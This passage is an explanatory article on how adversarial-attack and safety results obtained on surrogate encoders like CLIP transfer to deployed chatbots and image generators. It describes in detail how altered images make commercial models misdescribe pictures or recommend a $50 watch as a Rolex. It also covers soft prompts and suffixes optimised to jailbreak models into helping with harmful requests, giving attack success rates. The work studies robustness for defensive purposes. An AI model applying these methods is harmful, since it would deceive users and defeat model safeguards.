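# When safety results on encoder surrogates transfer to deployed generative systems

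## What encoders, generative systems and surrogates are

AI safety researchers often experiment on one model to draw conclusions about another. They may want to know whether a commercial chatbot will misread a doctored photo, or whether an image generator will stop producing nudity after an edit to its weights, but run the experiment on a model that is smaller, cheaper or open to inspection. The model they test is called a surrogate, and the system they want to learn about is the target system. How far results carry over from the surrogate to the target is an empirical question.

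In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) slightly altered the pixels in a picture of a $50 watch, using only public versions of CLIP, an image-and-text model that OpenAI released in 2021. The changes moved CLIP's numerical summary of the picture towards its summary of a Rolex Submariner, which costs about $10,000, but a human buyer would still see the same cheap watch. The researchers then showed ChatGPT the altered picture beside one of a $440 Casio G-Shock and asked for buying advice. ChatGPT recommended the $50 watch, although it had recommended the G-Shock when shown the original pictures.

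The researchers had no access to ChatGPT's weights and did not know its architecture. CLIP cannot recommend a watch or write a sentence. To understand the experiment, readers need to know a little about what CLIP does and where models like it fit inside larger systems.

### Contrastive encoders

An encoder turns an input into a vector, a list of numbers that later computation can use. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) has one encoder for images and one for text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two together on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the internet, to give each image a vector similar to that of its own text and dissimilar to those of other images' texts. A model trained this way is a contrastive encoder.

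Training proceeds in batches of N image-text pairs. For every image i and every text j in the batch, the encoders produce vectors, and the cosine similarity s_ij measures how closely the two vectors point the same way (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular). That gives N² similarities, of which only N belong to real pairs. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

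The left-hand fraction is the share of image i's total weight, across all the texts, that falls on its own text. The right-hand fraction is the same share computed for text i across all the images. The temperature τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect these shares. Training adjusts τ along with the model's other parameters, starting from 0.07.

Suppose a batch holds three pairs, and the encoders currently give these similarities:

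| | "a dog on grass" | "a wristwatch" | "a stone bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo of the dog | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| photo of the watch | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| photo of the bridge | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

At τ = 0.07, the dog photo's weights on the three captions are roughly 72.7, 17.4 and 4.2. Its own caption therefore gets 77% of the total, which adds −log 0.77, or 0.26, to the sum. In the first column, the right photo gets 85% of the dog caption's weight. The average of all six such logarithmic terms is about 0.14, compared with log 3, or about 1.10, if all nine similarities were equal. The next training step changes both encoders to raise the diagonal entries and lower the others, with the strongest push on the 0.20 between the dog photo and the watch caption, the worst mismatch. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each photo was compared with 32,767 wrong captions.

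Many newer systems use SigLIP instead of CLIP. SigLIP also matches images to text but, as *Firebolt-VL* (2026) describes, replaces the loss above with a sigmoid loss, which scores each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch.

A model like CLIP can classify pictures without further training. The user writes candidate labels as text, the text encoder turns each into a vector, and the model picks the label whose vector is closest to the picture's. CLIP outputs only similarity scores and cannot turn a vector back into words or pixels. Radford and colleagues list this as a limitation, because CLIP can only choose among concepts that someone supplies, while a captioning model could produce something new. They had started with a captioning model but dropped it because it needed too much computation. It learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled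 photos, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words occurred in the caption. Switching that simpler model to the contrastive loss made learning another four times more efficient.

### How generative systems use encoders

A vision-language model takes images and text and generates text. It is usually a chain of three parts. The vision encoder E cuts the image x into small patches and outputs a vector for each. A projector P, typically a layer or two, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model F then handles the converted patches as if they were words placed before the user's question q, and generates an answer:

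$$\text{answer} = F(P(E(x)),\, q)$$

The classic example is LLaVA, from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which joined the image encoder of a public CLIP model to a language model with a single trainable matrix. LLaVA uses the grid of patch features from around the encoder's last layer, rather than the single summary vector per image that CLIP's loss compares with captions.

The parts can differ greatly in size. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) used a projector of 50 million parameters to connect an encoder of about 400 million to GLM-5.2, a language model of 743 billion. They trained the projector and kept the other two parts frozen. This is now unusual, and Lee and colleagues note that the builders of most current vision-language models update the encoder and the language model together. Even an encoder that began as a public download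 may therefore have changed by the time the product ships. The Qwen team, for example, started from published SigLIP-2 checkpoints and continued training them, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Their model also merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token and feeds features from several of the encoder's layers into the language model, so image information does not enter only at the language model's input.

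In a text-to-image model, the encoder processes the prompt, so if the model uses either half of CLIP, it uses the text half. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes the parts of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. A text encoder, typically CLIP's, turns the prompt into vectors. A second network, the denoiser, starts from random noise in a compressed representation of an image and uses the prompt vectors to remove a little of the noise at each step. A decoder then expands the finished representation into pixels. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that current designs use a separately trained text encoder and keep it frozen.

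Image generators have changed text encoders over the years. Early models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 relied on CLIP-style encoders, according to *i1* (2026), and later ones brought in T5, a model trained only on text. Stable Diffusion 3 uses T5 alongside two CLIP text encoders. FLUX.1, another open family, uses T5 with one summary vector from CLIP, and the version of FLUX.2 that Spingarn and colleagues tested uses the language model Qwen3 without CLIP. So a finding about CLIP's text encoder concerns a component that some image generators use but that has no obvious counterpart in others.

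### What a product adds

ChatGPT and Claude include more than a model's weights, and the service may change an uploaded image before it reaches the encoder. Anthropic's developer guide *Vision* gives a maximum image size for each Claude model and says that the service shrinks anything larger. Under the rule in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, an image of 1920 by 1080 pixels becomes 1456 by 819 on models with the standard limit. The service then adds blank padding to two edges of every image, up to the next multiple of 28 pixels. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, which can weaken attacks that rely on tiny changes to individual pixels.

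The limit also depends on the model's generation. Claude 4.7 and later models receive the same image at full size. An update can therefore unintentionally change how the system processes an attacker's image, which may help or hinder the attack.

Deployed systems also have rules about content. Anthropic states that Claude refuses to name people in images and does not process explicit images that violate Anthropic's usage policy. An operator usually adds a system prompt, which is a block of instructions placed before the user's message that outsiders normally cannot read. Some products also have web search or a browser. Strictly, a conclusion about "ChatGPT" applies only to the whole system, including all of these parts, as it was on the dates of the test.

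### Kinds of surrogate and kinds of transfer

Some surrogates, called shared encoders, are also working parts of the target system. LLaVA, for example, uses CLIP's image encoder. If the encoder encodes an image wrongly, the error is already in the patch vectors that LLaVA's language model receives.

In the watch experiment, CLIP was an independent surrogate, a model that is trained separately from the target system and is not part of it. Any effect on ChatGPT had to depend on CLIP resembling whatever encoder OpenAI uses.

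A small proxy is a smaller model, ideally built by the same recipe, that researchers use to predict results for a larger one. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines proxy models as ones trained by the original recipe but with far less computing power, often by orders of magnitude. For example, the language model Qwen2.5 comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, so researchers can measure something on the smaller models and extrapolate to the larger ones.

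These distinctions are not always clear in real systems. For example, Qwen3-VL's encoder derives from a public SigLIP-2 checkpoint but has had extra training, so whether that checkpoint still counts as shared is a matter of degree.

Researchers also differ in what they transfer. In direct transfer, they take what they made on the surrogate and use it unchanged on the target. For example, Zhang and colleagues computed the watch picture on CLIP and uploaded the same file to ChatGPT. Researchers can also directly transfer part of a model. Kim and Qi observe that someone who edits CLIP's text encoder to suppress a concept can use the edited encoder in another image generator that also relies on CLIP.

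In method transfer, researchers take the procedure that worked on the surrogate and repeat it on the target. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) studies probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to flag harmful requests or false statements. Researchers must train a new probe for each model. The simplest probe the paper trains on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has 3,584 weights, one for each activation it reads, so it would not fit a model with wider layers, which has more activations. The training procedure carries over to the new model, along with a forecast of how well it will work.

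In a summary, "the attack transfers" can mean that one image fools many systems, or that an attacker with full access to each system could construct a new image for each. These are quite different threats to someone defending a closed product.

### The vocabulary of attacks

The altered watch picture is an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is the adversarial perturbation. To make one, Zhang and colleagues solve an optimisation problem over several public CLIP encoders f at once:

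$$\max_{x}\ \sum_{f} \cos\big(f(x),\, f(x_{\text{target}})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - x_{\text{source}} \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here the source is the picture people will look at (the cheap watch), and the target is the picture whose vector the attacker wants to imitate (the Rolex). At each step the algorithm computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the similarity, shifts the pixels to increase it, and pulls back any pixel that has moved too far from its original value. Most of the paper's images took 15,000 steps, with random transformations of the picture so that the result would not depend on one exact rendering.

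The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Colour values in an image file usually run from 0 to 255, and a common budget is 8/255, which lets a value of 120 end up anywhere between 112 and 128. A larger budget makes an attack easier to carry out but also easier to notice, so two attacks need to be compared at the same ε. Even a budget of 8/255 can leave visible traces in a high-resolution picture.

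The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended output, as judged by a stated test. Rates from very different tests should not be compared directly. When Zhang and colleagues altered photos of one celebrity to resemble another, they counted both how often the model named the intended wrong person and how often it failed to name the right one. The second is easier to achieve. In a different experiment, on photos of historical events, an attempt succeeded if the model declared the event fake, and another language model classified the answers.

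An attacker with white-box access has the attacked model's weights and can compute exactly how the output responds to each pixel. An attacker with black-box access has only the model's inputs and outputs, or less. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies a strict version in which the attacker sends the target no queries while preparing the image. The typical surrogate attack uses white-box access to the surrogate and black-box access to the target. In practice the attacker can often get some feedback from the target, since anyone with an account can try several candidate images and keep the one that works.

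### Why researchers use surrogates

Researchers most often use surrogates to save computation. An attack that optimises an image against a vision-language model's final answer has to run computations forwards and backwards through the entire chain at every step. An attack on the encoder alone skips the language model, which holds more than 99.9% of the parameters in the GLM-5.2 system above. Experiments on training need even more computation. König and colleagues point out that training a frontier language model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors, so its developers can do it only once and most outside researchers cannot do it at all. Anyone who wants to compare models trained with and without a safety measure therefore has to work at a small scale.

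The other common obstacle is that companies do not publish the weights of their leading commercial models, so outsiders cannot compute gradients on them. They can instead estimate gradients by sending a large number of queries, or work on a public model and hope the result transfers.

Some questions also need an answer before the target is ready for testing. A safety team that will monitor next year's model would like to know now how many labelled examples its probe will need, and Wu and Wei forecast that number from smaller models in the same family. The forecast assumes that the pattern in the smaller models continues at a larger scale. According to König and colleagues, the only way to find out is to run the experiment at that scale.

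## Why an effect at the encoder does or does not reach the output

To mislead ChatGPT, the altered watch picture had to shift the vectors from ChatGPT's own encoder, and that shift had to change the language model's answer. Zhang and colleagues base a definition on these two steps in *Grounding-Driven Attack*.

### Two links in a chain

Take an image x, a question q and the correct answer y, and let δ be a perturbation that an attacker has computed on a surrogate encoder S. The target system V has its own encoder, projector and language model: E_V, P_V and F_V. Encoder-based transferability is then

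$$\mathcal{T}(S \to V;\, x, q, y) = \mathbb{1}\big[\,F_V(P_V(E_V(x+\delta)),\, q) \neq y\,\big]$$

Each image scores 1 if the target system answers wrongly and 0 otherwise, so the average score over many images is an attack success rate. For an attack to succeed, the perturbation must first change the output of the target's own encoder, which Zhang and colleagues call cross-encoder transferability. That change must then pass through the projector and the language model and alter the answer, which they call encoder-to-model transferability.

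An attack can fail on most images even when each step toward the output succeeds fairly often. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of the perturbed images shift the target encoder's vectors far enough to matter, and 40% of those change the answer. The attack then succeeds on 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of images. A test on the surrogate alone would suggest a much higher rate, because the attack shifts the surrogate's vectors almost every time. If the target uses the same encoder as the surrogate, the first step almost always succeeds and the overall success rate is about 40%.

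The definition gives no threshold for its first condition, but it needs one because any perturbation changes the target's vectors at least slightly. The formula also counts images that the target would have got wrong anyway. In the paper's tests, one vision-language model, OpenFlamingo, mislabelled 54% of the unaltered pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes.

One experiment by Zhang and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the two links, though they do not measure them separately. They attacked LLaVA's captions of ordinary photos at a budget of 8/255, using four surrogates. An attack counted as successful if another model judged that the new caption could not describe the original photo. The table gives success rates for Attack-Bard, which pushes a photo's vectors away from their original values, and for GDA, the paper's own method.

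| Surrogate encoder | Attack-Bard | GDA |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (LLaVA's own encoder) | 38.4% | 55.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 21.0% | 36.6% |
| SigLIP | 24.6% | 34.2% |
| DINOv2-B (trained on images without text) | 16.4% | 19.6% |

In the first row the encoder is shared, yet 45% to 62% of attempts fail, and most of those failures presumably happen after the encoder. Attacks keep 55% to 66% of their original success rate with the smaller CLIP, and 35% to 43% with DINOv2. These percentages would estimate the strength of the first link if the second link were equally strong in every row. It probably isn't, because a small shift at the encoder is less likely than a large one to change the language model's output. Some of the successes in the last row may also be captions that LLaVA would have got wrong without any attack.

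### Which parts of an image matter to each model

Zhang and colleagues think much of the problem is that models depend on different regions of the same picture. They ranked each picture's patches by importance in each model and compared the rankings in two ways. The first is the overlap between the two models' top 20% of patches, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Two random selections of 20% would share 4% of the picture and cover 36%, for an overlap of about 0.11. The second is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

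| Comparison | Overlap of top 20% | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.156 | 0.157 |
| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.095 | −0.067 |
| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.112 | 0.032 |
| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.109 | 0.024 |
| SigLIP and caption-based map | 0.164 | 0.206 |
| LLaVA and caption-based map | 0.223 | 0.325 |

In the third row, LLaVA and its own encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, surprisingly agree no better than chance on which patches are important. The caption-based map in the last two rows comes from Grad-ECLIP, a method that finds the patches contributing most to CLIP's match between a picture and a caption. This map agrees better with LLaVA. An overlap of 0.223 means that about 36% of the top patches coincide, compared with 20% by chance.

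However, importance maps are only a rough guide to what a model depends on. An attacker using CLIP ViT-L/14 can change more than half of LLaVA's captions despite the chance-level agreement. A masking test gives more direct evidence because it measures how the output changes when parts of the image are hidden. Hiding the patches that Grad-ECLIP selected removed more of the caption's key words than hiding the same number of random patches.

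### Two networks that compute the same thing

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, give a more general account of why some attacks transfer. They wanted to explain why text jailbreaks often transfer between language models when two earlier teams had failed to make image jailbreaks transfer between vision-language models. Their explanation depends on whether the attacker changes something that every model receives in the same form, such as a pixel or a word (an input-space attack), or a vector inside the model (a representation-space attack).

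Their mathematical model has two networks. The first turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a vector of H numbers, and then takes a weighted sum of those numbers with weights w, called the readout:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

The second network uses the same representation after an invertible linear change Q, with a readout that compensates for it:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top} w$$

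Its output is w̃ · φ̃(x) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x), so the two networks give the same answer to every input.

An input-space attack replaces x with x + δ. Since x + δ is also an input, the two networks still produce equal outputs, and the second makes the same error as the first. This half of the proof holds for any δ and any invertible Q.

In a representation-space attack, the attacker adds δ to the internal vector instead. The first network's output changes by w · δ. The second network's output changes by w̃ · δ, which equals w · (Qδ). The effects are the same only if

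$$w \cdot (Q\delta) = w \cdot \delta$$

For this to hold for every δ, Qᵀw must equal w, which means that the two networks must have the same readout.

For example, let H = 2, φ(x) = (2, 1) and w = (1, 0), so the first network outputs 2. Let Q be a quarter turn anticlockwise. The second network then has the representation (1, −2) and the readout (0, −1), and it also outputs 2. Now add δ = (1, 0) to both representations. The first output rises to 3. The second representation becomes (2, −2), but its output stays at 2 because δ changes only the first coordinate, which has zero weight in the second readout.

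### How much survives a random rotation

To measure partial transfer, Gupta and colleagues assume that Q is a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, with every orientation equally likely. The most damaging δ of a given length points along w. The transfer ratio R is the effect of that δ on the second network divided by its effect on the first:

$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\lVert w \rVert^2} = \cos\theta$$

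Here θ is the angle between w and its rotated copy. In high dimensions two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so R is usually near zero. Its mean is zero and its sign is a coin toss, so the attack helps the second network as often as it harms it. The average size of R, ignoring the sign, is

$$\mathbb{E}|R| = \frac{\Gamma(H/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma((H+1)/2)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

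where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The paper also bounds the probability that R is large:

$$\Pr(|R| \ge t) \le 2\,e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}$$

The summary vector of CLIP ViT-L/14 has 768 numbers, and several of the language models in the paper use vectors of 4,096.

| H | Average size of R | Upper bound on the chance that R exceeds 0.1 in size |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.029 | 4.3% |
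| 4,096 | 0.012 | about 3 in a billion |

The average magnitude of harm falls as one over the square root of H, so a network needs four times as many dimensions to halve it. Gupta and colleagues write that the magnitude falls exponentially with the dimension, but that is true only of the probability in the last column. An attacker who could enlarge the internal perturbation 35-fold would on average make up for the loss at H = 768, and could deal with the sign by trying both δ and −δ. Real attackers can seldom do this, because they can usually reach the internal vectors only through the input.

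### Experiments on real networks

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers with different random seeds, and each reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They then took 20 pictures from one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make a classifier assign them to another chosen class. They added the perturbation either to the pixels or to the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They optimised each attack on one, three, five or seven of the classifiers and tried it on others.

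The pixel attacks worked about as well on new classifiers as on the original ones, or slightly worse. The internal attacks succeeded on the classifiers used to compute them but mostly failed on classifiers that differed only in random seed, with some transfer at layer 1. Larger budgets strengthened the internal attacks on the original classifiers but didn't improve transfer, and neither did optimising on more classifiers. The pixel result is less impressive given its budgets, which ran from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest of these is about 64/255, eight times the common budget of 8/255.

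For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are series of vectors that an attacker inserts where the model expects word vectors. These vectors need not correspond to real words. The researchers optimised soft prompts of 80 vectors to make a model comply with the harmful requests in the AdvBench collection. A soft prompt can only be used in models with the same vector length, so they grouped eight models by length: two with 2,048 numbers per vector, three with 4,096 and three with 5,120. They attacked each model five times and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the answers from 1 to 5 for how much they helped with the harmful request.

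Soft prompts that worked on one model overwhelmingly failed on the others in its group. However, the optimisation's success on the original model varied a lot from one random start to the next, and Gupta and colleagues accept that this limits what they can conclude about language models.

A follow-up experiment is more convincing because it produced transfer. The researchers fine-tuned one Llama 3 model of 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 closely related models. Soft prompts now transferred consistently, and many worked as well on the new model as on the original. On 100 text samples, the internal vectors of any two of these models had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

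The last set of experiments used 16 vision-language models from the Prismatic suite, which combines various public encoders and language models. The researchers optimised a text suffix on two models at a time, using 25 harmful requests, and tested it on the other 14. A single suffix's success rate on those models ranged from 0 to 100%. Success tended to be higher when the new model had the same language model. Sharing a vision encoder made little or no difference, but this is weak evidence about encoders because the models received no images in this test.

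Just after the projector, no two systems had similar vectors for the same CIFAR-10 pictures. By the last layer of the language model, systems built on the same language model had very similar vectors. The attacks transferred when they were optimised directly on the post-projector vectors, bypassing the encoder and projector.

The attack transfers at the point where the systems' image vectors are least alike because the condition in the proof concerns the readout, which here is the language model. Two systems with the same language model will respond to an inserted vector in much the same way, even if their projectors produce dissimilar vectors from the same image. This suggests that for attacks on images, much of the difficulty lies in getting the intended vector through another system's encoder and projector.

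### Where the theory is weak

The theorem does not by itself explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer. An image is an input, so by the first half of the proof, a change to its pixels should transfer perfectly between two systems that compute the same function. Gupta and colleagues treat text as the true input of a vision-language model and an image as more like a disturbance of its activations. This seems strained, since every system receives the same pixels. A simpler explanation is that two vision-language models don't compute the same function of the pixels, particularly for images unlike their training data. Images computed on CLIP do sometimes mislead commercial systems, as with the watch, so a theory that ruled out transfer would be wrong.

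The random rotation is also close to a worst case for the attacker, because it assumes that the two networks have no coordinates in common. Q can be far from random when models share an ancestor, as the fine-tuned Llama models show. It may also be far from random for deployed encoders that began as public checkpoints, such as Qwen3-VL's.

For encoders with no common ancestor, the assumption holds up better. Researchers led by a different Gupta, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out that rotating all the vectors together leaves every similarity in the contrastive loss unchanged, so nothing in the loss favours one orientation over another. They compared OpenAI's CLIP with three separately trained models: a CLIP trained on other data, SigLIP, and FLAVA, another image-and-text model. Before any adjustment, the cosine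 similarity between two models' vectors for the same pet photo was near zero. They then subtracted each model's average vector and looked for the rotation Q that brought the two sets of vectors closest together:

$$\hat Q = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert \tilde X - QX \rVert_F^2$$

The columns of X and X̃ are the two models' vectors for the same photos. After a single rotation, Q, the similarity rose to about 0.8–0.9. Q also aligned the text vectors, although it was fitted only on images, and fitting it on photos of 10 to 15 pet breeds was enough for it to work on the remaining breeds. More flexible maps fitted the images better but did worse on text, which supports the idea that the main difference between these models is a rotation.

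Q therefore hinders representation-space attacks only while the attacker doesn't know it. Someone who can read both models' vectors for a few hundred pictures can estimate Q and rotate the perturbation to match. An ordinary ChatGPT user can't do this, because the product does not show its encoder's vectors.

For pixel attacks the result favours the attacker. Suppose that E_V(x) ≈ Q E_S(x) holds for altered pictures as well as ordinary ones. A rotation preserves angles, so

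$$\cos\big(E_V(x+\delta),\, E_V(x_{\text{target}})\big) \approx \cos\big(E_S(x+\delta),\, E_S(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

and a watch that looks like a Rolex to the surrogate also looks like one to the target's encoder. The attacker never needs to know Q. But Gupta, Kansal and colleagues fitted and tested Q on ordinary photos, and an adversarial picture is unusual by design. In the experiment on LLaVA above, switching the surrogate from LLaVA's own CLIP to SigLIP cut GDA's success from 55.4% to 34.2%, so the relation probably holds only in part for such pictures. LLaVA also uses patch vectors, and the rotation study aligned the summary vectors.

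*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies the same freedom in a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. It proves that under idealised gradient descent the starting weights permanently affect the representation, however much data the network gets. Adding weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, removes all of that freedom except a rotation, which is roughly the case Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed. Several of the theory's predictions failed on networks outside the theorem's conditions.

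### Evidence for and against convergence

If separately trained models are becoming more alike, surrogates should become better stand-ins over time. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation despite differences in design, data and type of input. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but notes no consensus on what the models are converging to. Other recent work is more sceptical, and much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure similarity.

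One measure is neighbour overlap. For each item in a test set, the researcher lists its k nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many appear on both lists. Another is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the pairwise similarities at once. If K and L hold the dot products between the same items in the two models, then in its simplest form

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(KK)\,\mathrm{Tr}(LL)}}$$

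Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that CKA rises with model size even for unrelated representations. Wider models score higher by chance, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the pairing between images and captions many times, took a high score from the shuffled data as the new zero, and rescaled so that a perfect match still scored 1. Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.50 with a chance threshold of 0.40, and a pair of larger models scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52. Both corrected scores are about 0.17, so the apparent growth is an artefact.

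Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered CKA's correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while neighbour overlap's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that models converge on which items are close to each other, but that there is little evidence their overall geometry converges.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) also provides evidence against using CKA as a sign of learning. Among language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, randomly initialised models had a CKA of 0.864, while trained models had only 0.612. Some of the similarity must therefore come from the architecture.

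Even neighbour overlap depends on the size of the collection being searched. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested image and text models on much larger collections. Each model found better matches, but the two no longer picked the same one. Shi and colleagues reply that overlap falls partly because a larger collection makes the test harder. Ten neighbours are 1% of a set of 1,000 items but 0.001% of a million, so keeping k (the number of neighbours compared) at ten requires the models to agree on much finer distinctions. Overlap falls much less if k grows with the collection.

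In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the important distinction is between relationships and distances. They connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and found that larger models increasingly agreed on the links. When they also required the lengths of the links to match, agreement weakened and the trend with size flattened. They take the shared links as evidence that global structure converges. Shi and colleagues are less sure, because about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, which is local information.

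Shi and colleagues also question the correction that removed the trend in CKA. On LLaMA-1, one family of language models, it changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. They attribute this to how the chance level grows when researchers report only the best pair of layers. The trend kept its sign when the layers were fixed in advance. They regard global convergence as an open question.

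None of these measures can detect a rotation. If one model's vectors are the other's multiplied by a random rotation, all distances and dot products stay the same, so neighbour overlap and CKA are both exactly 1. But a representation-space attack would still fail to transfer. In the experiments on soft prompts, some pairs of independent language models had a CKA as high as 0.99 while the cosine similarity between their vectors was below 0.05. A high CKA is therefore no reason to expect an internal perturbation to transfer.

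Convergence between encoders matters more for attacks on pixels, though it may be enough for the encoders to agree on which images are neighbours. An attacker who wants a cheap watch recommended needs the target's encoder to place it nearer to Rolexes than to other cheap watches. The exact distances matter less. Agreement on neighbours is also the form of convergence with the most support, but researchers have mainly measured it on ordinary pictures and captions, and often between a vision model and a language model rather than two image encoders.

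## Adversarial images that make a model misdescribe a picture

Attacks on image descriptions test whether encoders also agree about altered pictures. The attacker changes a photo slightly until a public encoder gives it nearly the same vector as a different photo, then asks a commercial model to describe the altered photo. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered a photo of a panda to match a photo of a dog. A person still sees the panda, but GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all described a dog. They also described an altered photo of a pizza as elephants.

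The objective is the same as for the watch picture. The attack is targeted, so it succeeds only if the model describes roughly what the attacker's chosen picture shows. An untargeted attack pushes the picture's vector away from where it started, and any wrong description counts as a success. That is much easier, so a targeted attack that works 60% of the time may be stronger than an untargeted one that works 80% of the time.

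### From AttackVLM to M-Attack-V2

According to *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), AttackVLM began this line of work in 2023. Its developers used CLIP and BLIP, another image-and-text model, as surrogates. They found that altering a photo to bring its encoding closer to that of another photo worked better than bringing it closer to that of a written description. M-Attack later matched regions of the two pictures instead of whole pictures, on several encoders at once, and succeeded on more than 90% of attempts against GPT-4o. Some of M-Attack's developers then built M-Attack-V2.

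M-Attack-V2 addresses a problem in M-Attack, whose successive steps had almost nothing in common. Because an encoder's grid of patches is fixed, shifting the view by a few pixels changes what every patch contains. Even when two views overlapped heavily, the pixel changes that M-Attack computed for them were nearly unrelated. M-Attack-V2 averages the changes over several views, which keeps what they have in common. This probably helps transfer, because a change that depends on exactly where one surrogate's grid falls is unlikely to work on an encoder with a different grid.

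The table shows success rates on 100 pairs of pictures at a budget of 16/255. AttackVLM uses one encoder at a time, and its column gives the best result from three encoders. The last column gives results for M-Attack-V2 with two surrogates from outside the CLIP family added to its usual four CLIP encoders.

| Target | AttackVLM | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, more surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
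| GPT-6 Astra | 2% | 40% | 60% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3% | 40% | 61% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 24% | 76% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 85% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2% | 88% | 95% | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 5% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

M-Attack-V2 still outperforms M-Attack on a larger sample, but the success rates are lower. On 1,000 pairs, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 53% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 61% on GPT-6 Luna, compared with 28%, 26% and 32% for M-Attack.

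The figures for the GPT-6 models are also noisy. Elsewhere in the paper, with what appear to be the same settings, M-Attack-V2 scores 68% and 69% on GPT-6 Astra, and 58% and 72% on GPT-6 Luna. Some scatter is expected because the models answered with their normal random variation, but with an 18-point spread on Luna, a difference of five or ten points between two attacks doesn't mean much.

The perturbation budget matters even more, and its effect depends on the target. The next table shows results for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7, and for Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack, VISTA, on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The VISTA results are for the version that queries the target while preparing the picture.

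| Budget | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 13% | 57% | 26% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 44% | 98% | 82% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 68% | 100% | 97% | 70% |

Someone who tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 only at 8/255 would conclude that it resists these attacks. At 16/255, most of them succeed.

Many people miss the changes even at the largest of these budgets. Zhao and colleagues asked participants to sort altered pictures from untouched ones. Participants caught 42% of the altered pictures at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255. Unlike ordinary users, they knew that some of the pictures were altered.

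### One surrogate or several

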